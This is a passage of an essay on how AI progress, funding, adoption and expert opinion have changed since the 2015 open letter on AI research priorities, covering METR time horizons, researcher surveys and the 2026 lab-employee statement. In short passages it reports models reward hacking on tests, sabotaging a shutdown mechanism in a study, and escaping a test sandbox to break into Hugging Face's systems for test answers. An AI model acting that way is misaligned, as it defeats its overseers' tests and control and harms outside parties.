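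The best-known measure of that is the "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people needed, and the horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can work alone.

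In an update that January, METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time was 131 days among models released since 2023 and 89 days among those released since 2024. At these three rates, the horizon would grow about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 was 3.5 minutes. Doubling every 196 days would have brought the best models to just under two hours by November 2025, but METR estimated 5 hours 20 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

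The acceleration is probably real, since two hours is below METR's entire uncertainty range for that model, nearly 3 to about 12 hours. Its size is much less certain. When METR changed its set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take them eight hours or more. By May 2026 it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

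The research group Epoch AI tested the shape of progress more directly in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Its researchers tried eight kinds of curve on each of four measures of ability, from a straight line to a curve that shoots up to infinity. They fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. On three of the measures, progress had sped up since 2023. The best description was two separate straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

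The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, which isn't what companies have been training them for. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

Epoch AI's index combines many tests on one scale. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus did so by 0.3 points. By June 2024 the record was 130. OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and one of them scored 136.6, so a single release added about as much as earlier models had been gaining in a year. The record then rose by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, and reached 162.5 in June 2026. Progress looked flat in 2023, but this may be partly noise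 because GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points either way.

The scale of this index is arbitrary, so a straight line on it doesn't prove that progress was steady. Nobody knows whether the step from 130 to 140 is as large as the step from 150 to 160. The cause of the speed-up is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the speed-up to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Companies changed several things around that time, including how much they relied on reinforcement learning and how much computing power a model could use for each answer.

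Most of these tests are in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's work and also covered tasks requiring judgement. METR had asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings fit the mathematical results, in which machines have been more impressive at answering questions than at choosing which questions to work on.

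Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR would expect some gap, because it describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, which is a more serious problem for anyone relying on the trend, although four months is a short period.

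The strongest recent evidence of acceleration comes from a single company. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that its models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported an estimate of 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

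If "steadily" means with a roughly constant doubling time, it therefore describes progress up to about 2023 reasonably well. Since 2024, progress in programming and mathematics has been faster than the word implies. For work that depends on judgement, nobody has measurements that go back far enough to tell whether progress has been steady.

### Money and progress

The signatories of the 2015 letter described a loop in which AI good enough to sell attracts money, which pays for more research. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He adds that companies spend this revenue on more computing power, which keeps the loop going.

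Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) lists the companies' later plans for 2026, which add up to as much as $740 billion. At that rate, the four would spend the $400–500 million that Google reportedly paid for DeepMind in 2014 about every five or six hours, though not all of the spending is for AI.

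The median respondent to the 2016 survey estimated that AI research would have made 40% less progress over the previous decade with half the funding. The estimates were 30% less progress with half as many researchers, and 50% less if computing costs had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold. These were guesses from about 60 to 70 people per question, but they imply diminishing returns. If half the funding produces 60% of the progress, then by the same rule doubling the funding produces only about 1.7 times as much progress.

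Diminishing returns would explain why the loop produced steady rather than runaway progress for so long. Until 2024, companies increased training compute four- to fivefold a year, and METR's time horizon grew about 3.6-fold a year. Exponential growth in resources kept progress at a constant rate, as one would expect if the remaining problems were getting harder almost as fast as spending was growing.

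The recent acceleration doesn't seem to come from money alone. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change at Anthropic. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. In informal polls, some of them put the speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR gave these answers little weight. METR also found that AI systems had not yet done major, high-impact training work on their own. The signatories described a loop that runs through customers and investors, whereas a loop in which AI helps build better AI is closer to the intelligence explosion that the San Juan participants had debated. A doubling of pace is a very mild version of that explosion.

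Investment also no longer follows sales, as it did in the commercial loop the signatories described. By 2026 companies were spending far ahead of sales. The building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning more cash was going out than coming in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). If the expected revenue doesn't arrive, disappointing sales can lead to cuts in investment, as they did in the late 1980s.

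### Use, work and public opinion

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, had reached 53% of the population by the time of the 2026 AI Index, spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet did. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reports this figure and $285.9 billion of AI investment in the United States. AI's impact on society has clearly increased, as the signatories forecast, though far less growth would also have been consistent with their forecast.

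The effects on work are harder to establish. Respondents to METR's (2026) survey of AI use estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. They estimated that their work was 1.3 times as valuable with AI in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR thinks may be because they had in mind earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI was helping them. This is a good reason to treat the other groups' estimates as upper limits.

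Official figures and payroll records are better evidence about jobs, but researchers read them differently. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payrolls by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues, found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), from the Budget Lab at Yale, found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole. Both findings can be right, because young workers in exposed occupations such as programming and customer service are a small share of all workers. Only 23% of Americans saw AI's effect on the labour market as positive, according to the AI Index.

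In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published that October, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast". Horvitz had worried in 2014 that public anxiety might hold back valuable research. That anxiety has since appeared, but investment has so far kept growing.

### What the signatories did not foresee

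The biggest surprise was the general-purpose language model. This is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, which companies then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. The 2015 letter lists successes on separate tasks, such as speech recognition and translation, and nothing in it suggests that one system might soon write essays and code, translate, and prove theorems. In 2016, Grace and colleagues also treated essays, translation, simple programming and mathematics as separate milestones, and asked for a date for each.

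Andrew Ng argued in 2015 that the supply of labelled examples limited deep learning. Language models largely escaped this limit, because the next word in a text serves as the label. Ng's broader point, that AI would need significantly different ideas, was partly right, but the ideas arrived within a few years. Brooks's warning about mistaking performance for competence has held up better. According to the AI Index, models that outperform people on doctoral-level science questions still fail at reading analogue clocks, and AI agents fail in about one attempt in three.

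General-purpose models also did not fit the priorities paper's division of research into short-term and long-term. By the mid-2020s, broadly capable systems were ordinary consumer products that raised both sets of problems at once.

Several of the paper's long-term concerns have become practical ones. The clearest case is validity, which a textbook example in 2015 illustrated with a robot vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt in order to clean it up again. Testers now routinely find agents exploiting flaws in their tests in a similar way, which can distort the measurements people use to judge whether AI is becoming dangerous. Before METR publishes a time horizon, it therefore searches the agent's attempts for this behaviour, known as reward hacking. Software flags suspicious attempts, several people review them, and METR changes the scores where necessary. It has also removed or rewritten tasks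 that were easy to cheat on.

The evidence on control is more disputed. Schlatter and colleagues (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave leading models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer might shut down partway through. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks, even when explicitly told not to. This is close to what Bostrom had predicted. But the setting was artificial, and the models may have been weighing two conflicting instructions rather than pursuing survival in any lasting way.

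Russell and his co-authors were right that mathematical proof would become more important, but they hoped it would be used to verify that AI systems would behave safely, which hasn't happened. By late 2026, AI systems were producing computer-checked proofs of famous theorems, but nobody had proved anything comparable about how a large language model will behave.

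## What do AI researchers agree on now?

The signatories of the 2015 letter had no survey to cite for their "broad consensus". Since then, pollsters have surveyed thousands of AI researchers, and employees of the largest AI companies have issued their own statement. Most researchers still see progress, and many more of them want extra safety research than did in 2016. They disagree about when AI will match people, how dangerous it will be, and whether it should develop faster or slower.

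### The author surveys of 2022 and 2023

Katja Grace and her team repeated their 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 version went to researchers who had published at the same two machine learning conferences, and 738 answered. For 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading conferences and journals and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published both sets of results in October 2025. The questions hardly changed, so the three years can be set side by side:

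| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance that HLMI turns out extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that HLMI turns out extremely good | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
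| Saw faster progress in the second half of their time in their area | 67% | 56% | 60% |
| Saw faster progress in the first half | 10% | 18% | 17% |

The last two rows come closest to testing the letter's claim about progress. Each time, a majority said progress had accelerated, though the majority was smaller than in 2016. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years, so these answers cover a short and unusually eventful period.

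Researchers' expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) became one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months before October 2023, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date would have stayed the same if AI had progressed as researchers expected, so the shift suggests that it advanced faster.

AI researchers were still too cautious about mathematics. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gives a combined forecast of 22 years for proving theorems fit for the top journals, about half the 2016 figure. For solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, the forecast is 27 years. OpenAI published its solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, three years after the preprint.

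Question wording affected the answers as much as before. Respondents who gave a date for HLMI put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The date for automating every occupation was again about seventy years later than the date for automating every task. Grace had pointed out in 2015 that researchers' estimates of past progress implied a far later date for human-level AI than they gave when asked directly. By 2023 that gap had shrunk, and the two methods gave 19 and 24 years.

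In the preprint, Grace and colleagues noted "a lack of apparent consensus among AI experts on the future of AI". The journal version's introduction omits that sentence, but they still describe a wide range of views on almost every question. The researchers surveyed seem to have noticed this disagreement. In 2016 more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, but by 2023 only 44% did.

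### What the 5% figure is worth

The best-known result is the median estimate of a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Newspapers reported it widely in January 2024, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* was among the critical responses.

Grace, in *FAQ*, gives good reasons to doubt that people who worry about extinction were more likely to reply. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. She also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no strong reason to volunteer, and their median was also 5%.

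It's harder to know what respondents meant by 5%. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events, and answers to different versions of the question differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most graduates, but some may have written 5% to mean "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out".

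Other surveys give lower figures. The median was 2% in a 2019 survey, also of machine learning researchers. In a 2022 project, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Among specialists in computational linguistics, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

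AI researchers do not agree on how likely an extremely bad outcome is, and the median hides most of the disagreement. In 2023, 38% of researchers surveyed gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, while 42% gave it less than 5%. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though public warnings about AI had multiplied. In the same survey, 55% said people's concerns about future AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research.

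The figures show that some AI researchers are worried too, not just people outside the field. Oren Etzioni's 2016 article was titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity," but no survey since then supports so unqualified a claim.

### A panel that answers every month

Grace's surveys are snapshots, and the latest published one dates from 2023. Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has asked a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every month. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute promised to map the full range of their views.

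The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) from April and May 2026. AGI was defined as a commercial system that does better than nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050.

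The 2050 estimate assumes that AGI will come eventually. The panel's figures imply an 80% chance that it will and, if it does, an even chance that it comes by 2050. The overall chance that AGI has arrived is therefore 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% only in the later 2050s.

This AGI is also an easier target than HLMI, which has to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. Yet the panel's date is about ten years later than the one the researchers Grace surveyed gave for HLMI in 2023. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, and its question requires a majority to agree that AGI exists, so the later date doesn't show that AI researchers have become more cautious. In an open online survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. That project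 had published the "AI 2027" scenario of very rapid progress, and people who expect such progress may be more likely to answer its survey. The dates for something like human-level AI range over nearly thirty years, depending on who answers.

One of the panel's short-range forecasts may prove too cautious. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours with an 80% success rate, up from 1.5 hours when the round opened. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR measured the best model at 3.1 hours for the same success rate.

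The Forecasting Research Institute has had to correct one of its own results. It first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked them to predict what share of the panel would choose that description when the time came. After readers pointed out the error, the institute revised both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

### From a request for research to a prohibition

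Since 2015, people have called for more and more in public statements about AI. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. The participants drafted principles for AI, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. None of the principles set a deadline or gave anyone a specific task. In one, the participants wrote that "there being no consensus", people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's abilities. In another, they called for strict safety and control measures for systems that improve themselves.

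In March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4 appeared, the institute used its next major letter to call on all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They could sign it easily because it called the risk a global priority but didn't call on any company to act.

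AI researchers as a whole did not support a pause, although a letter calling for one drew more than 30,000 signatures. In October 2023, Grace's team asked researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 38% chose faster progress, 27% chose the current speed, and 35% chose slower progress, including only 5% who chose "much slower".

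The institute went further on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its new statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute later reported 134,015.

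In 2015 the signatories said a broad consensus already existed, and they used it to justify a modest amount of research. If they had been wrong, the loss would have been some grant money. In 2025 a broad consensus became a condition for building superintelligence, which would stay prohibited as long as experts disagreed. Expert doubt therefore now counts against building superintelligence, whereas in 2015 doubt about AI's progress would have counted against funding research.

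The statement doesn't define the consensus it requires. It could mean 70% agreement or 95%, among machine learning researchers, safety specialists or scientists in general. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, since the prohibition would end once people met the conditions. But experts whose estimates of the chance of extinction differ by more than a factor of ten are unlikely to agree soon that superintelligence is safe, and until they do, the demand would work as a ban.

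The publicity also claimed more agreement than there was. Hardin (2026) wrote in the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that leading experts believed superintelligence was less than ten years away. Some do, but the median dates for roughly human-level AI were 2047 in Grace's survey and 2050 on the forecasting panel. Max Tegmark added that "experts want to ban it" and that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. The poll released with the statement had found that 5% of Americans supported the current state of unregulated development. The other 95% either didn't support it or had no opinion, which is a much weaker result. The poll's more relevant finding was that 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable.

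### The companies' own employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They saw "a real risk" that AI's abilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that the world lacked "the technical and governance tools" to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

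The signatories did not ask for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause later, with an outside party checking that every company complied.

The timing helps explain the response. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Like the vacuum cleaner in Russell and Norvig's textbook, but on a much larger scale, they pursued a high score in a way that defeated the purpose of the test.

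The signatories in 2015 wrote that AI was progressing "steadily". Eleven years later, many of the people building AI feared that its progress would not stay steady. Signatories of the 2026 statement included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

A copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was glad that this was "consensus across labs", and the head of a watchdog group told Nolan much the same. Andrew Trask used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% across the three. The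 staff numbers presumably include many people who don't work on AI, and some employees hadn't had time to sign, so support was probably wider than 4%. But like the 2015 letter, the list doesn't measure how many researchers agree.

The 2026 statement is stronger evidence of what its signatories believe than the 2015 one, because employees asked for tools that could hold back their own companies' main product. Nearly a quarter of them chose not to give their names. But a company loses much less from a limit that also applies to its competitors than from one that applies only to itself, and some critics dismissed the effort as serving the companies' profits.

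The signatories also had very different reasons for signing. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to slow down to survive. Another OpenAI employee, who signed as Vie McCoy, opposed stopping and looked forward to living alongside many superintelligent systems. As in 2015, the wording was mild enough for people with different views to sign. thezvi approved of this and called one phrase "maximally ambiguous on purpose".

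Nate Soares of MIRI had been impressed by the agreement in San Juan but was less impressed this time. He objected to the opening sentence, in which the signatories say only that a better future "is not guaranteed". He said experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a more than 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it at once. The comparison is fair even at 2%, but only a small minority of researchers hold views near his upper figure. In Grace's 2023 survey, only one researcher in ten gave an outcome on the scale of extinction at least a 25% chance.

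### Where some of the 2015 signatories stand

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all signed the 2015 letter but now disagree. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he and Bengio signed the 2025 call for a prohibition. So did Russell, the physicist Frank Wilczek and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had all signed in 2015.

Bengio has changed his mind mainly about timing, since he already supported safety research in 2016. In Hardin's announcement, Bengio said that AI "could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within just a few years". He wants scientists to first work out how to design systems that cannot harm people.

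LeCun's views have changed the least. He saw no reason to worry in 2015, and he opposed the pause in 2023. He doesn't think that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and in late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that takes a different approach, building systems that learn how the physical world works. His disagreement with Bengio is partly about engineering, because if LeCun is right about language models, the machines that Bengio fears are further off and will work differently from today's.

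Others still build what they warn about. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a company whose only goal is to build a safe superintelligence, which Hinton, his former teacher, wants to prohibit for now. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists Sutskever among those who signed in 2026. Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 warning about extinction and still runs Google DeepMind. Colleagues of his signed in 2026. Neither Nolan nor thezvi names him as a signatory that year, but that doesn't prove he disagreed.

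Elon Musk paid for the first AI safety grants in 2015. In 2023 he signed the call for a pause and founded a rival AI company, xAI. thezvi singled out xAI, now part of SpaceX, as the one "conspicuously missing" from the 2026 list. The people closest to the original letter have been more consistent. Viktoriya Krakovna, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and János Kramár, who gave "major input" to the priorities paper, both work at Google now and signed in 2026.

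### Whether AI will spread slowly

Some researchers think that all these statements rest on a mistaken picture of how technology changes society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people will remain in control of AI and that its effects will take decades to arrive. They still consider it important, and compare it with electricity and the internet.

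Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. A model may improve in months, but a hospital has to test a product, train its staff, satisfy regulators and reorganise its work before patients benefit. Similarly, factory owners gained little from electric motors until decades later, when they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which gives society time to adapt. They would therefore spend more effort on making institutions resilient than on preventing a superintelligence.

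One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. This only partly answers them, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user even if their work hasn't changed. Eric Horvitz's complaint in 2014 that hospitals were ignoring AI methods that already worked fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better.

"Pacing the Frontier" warns of a risk that slow adoption wouldn't prevent. If AI automates AI research, the important changes will happen inside a few companies that want them and already have the computers, without any hospital or regulator having to adopt anything first. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research also depends on experiments and on experience from the outside world, which take time. That is plausible for medicine and robotics but less so for mathematics and programming, where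 a computer can check the results.

Adoption isn't necessary for harm either. According to Nolan, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. However, the incident caused limited damage and Hugging Face contained it unaided, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's faith in resilience.

The forecasting panel offers a rough measure of how experts see this dispute. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of human beings at level 10. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 24% and level 10 11%. They thought AI as likely to surpass electricity as to match it, and gave a 30% chance to a smaller impact. Among experts who had answered the same question nine months earlier,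 the share who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The most popular single guess is that AI will be a "normal" technology on the scale of electricity, though having that much impact within fifteen years would be much faster than electricity managed.

### What is left of the 2015 agreement

The request for research has gained more support than anything else in the 2015 letter. In Grace's surveys, the share of researchers who wanted more safety research rose by about twenty percentage points between 2016 and 2022, and hardly changed in 2023 despite ChatGPT and the public warnings. More researchers also take Russell's argument about badly chosen goals seriously. In 2016, 39% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and in 2023 54% did. They also rated the problem as harder than before. But they still did not generally think it was more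 valuable to work on than other problems in AI, so there is still a gap between approving of safety research and wanting to do it.

Researchers also agree more about what people might do with AI than about what AI might do by itself. In 2023, 86% of those surveyed thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful weapons and of dictators using it to control their populations. Researchers can share these concerns without having a view on superintelligence, just as they could sign the 2015 open letter without one.

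Researchers are most divided over whether today's methods lead to human-level AI. The AAAI surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research, which a panel completed in spring 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly from universities, 19% were from corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). TechSpot reports that 76% thought that adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The exact figure means little because respondents chose to answer an open survey. But scepticism was evidently common in universities little more than a year before the companies' employees warned that their own models might soon take over AI research.

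The two groups may disagree less than they seem to. Companies have added new methods, such as training models to reason, as well as more data and computing power, so a respondent could have doubted that scale alone would be enough and still have expected AGI soon. Employees of AI companies may also be too impressed by their own products, or academics without access to the strongest models may underestimate them.

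The two groups still agree on priorities. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes another result from the AAAI survey, in which 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.
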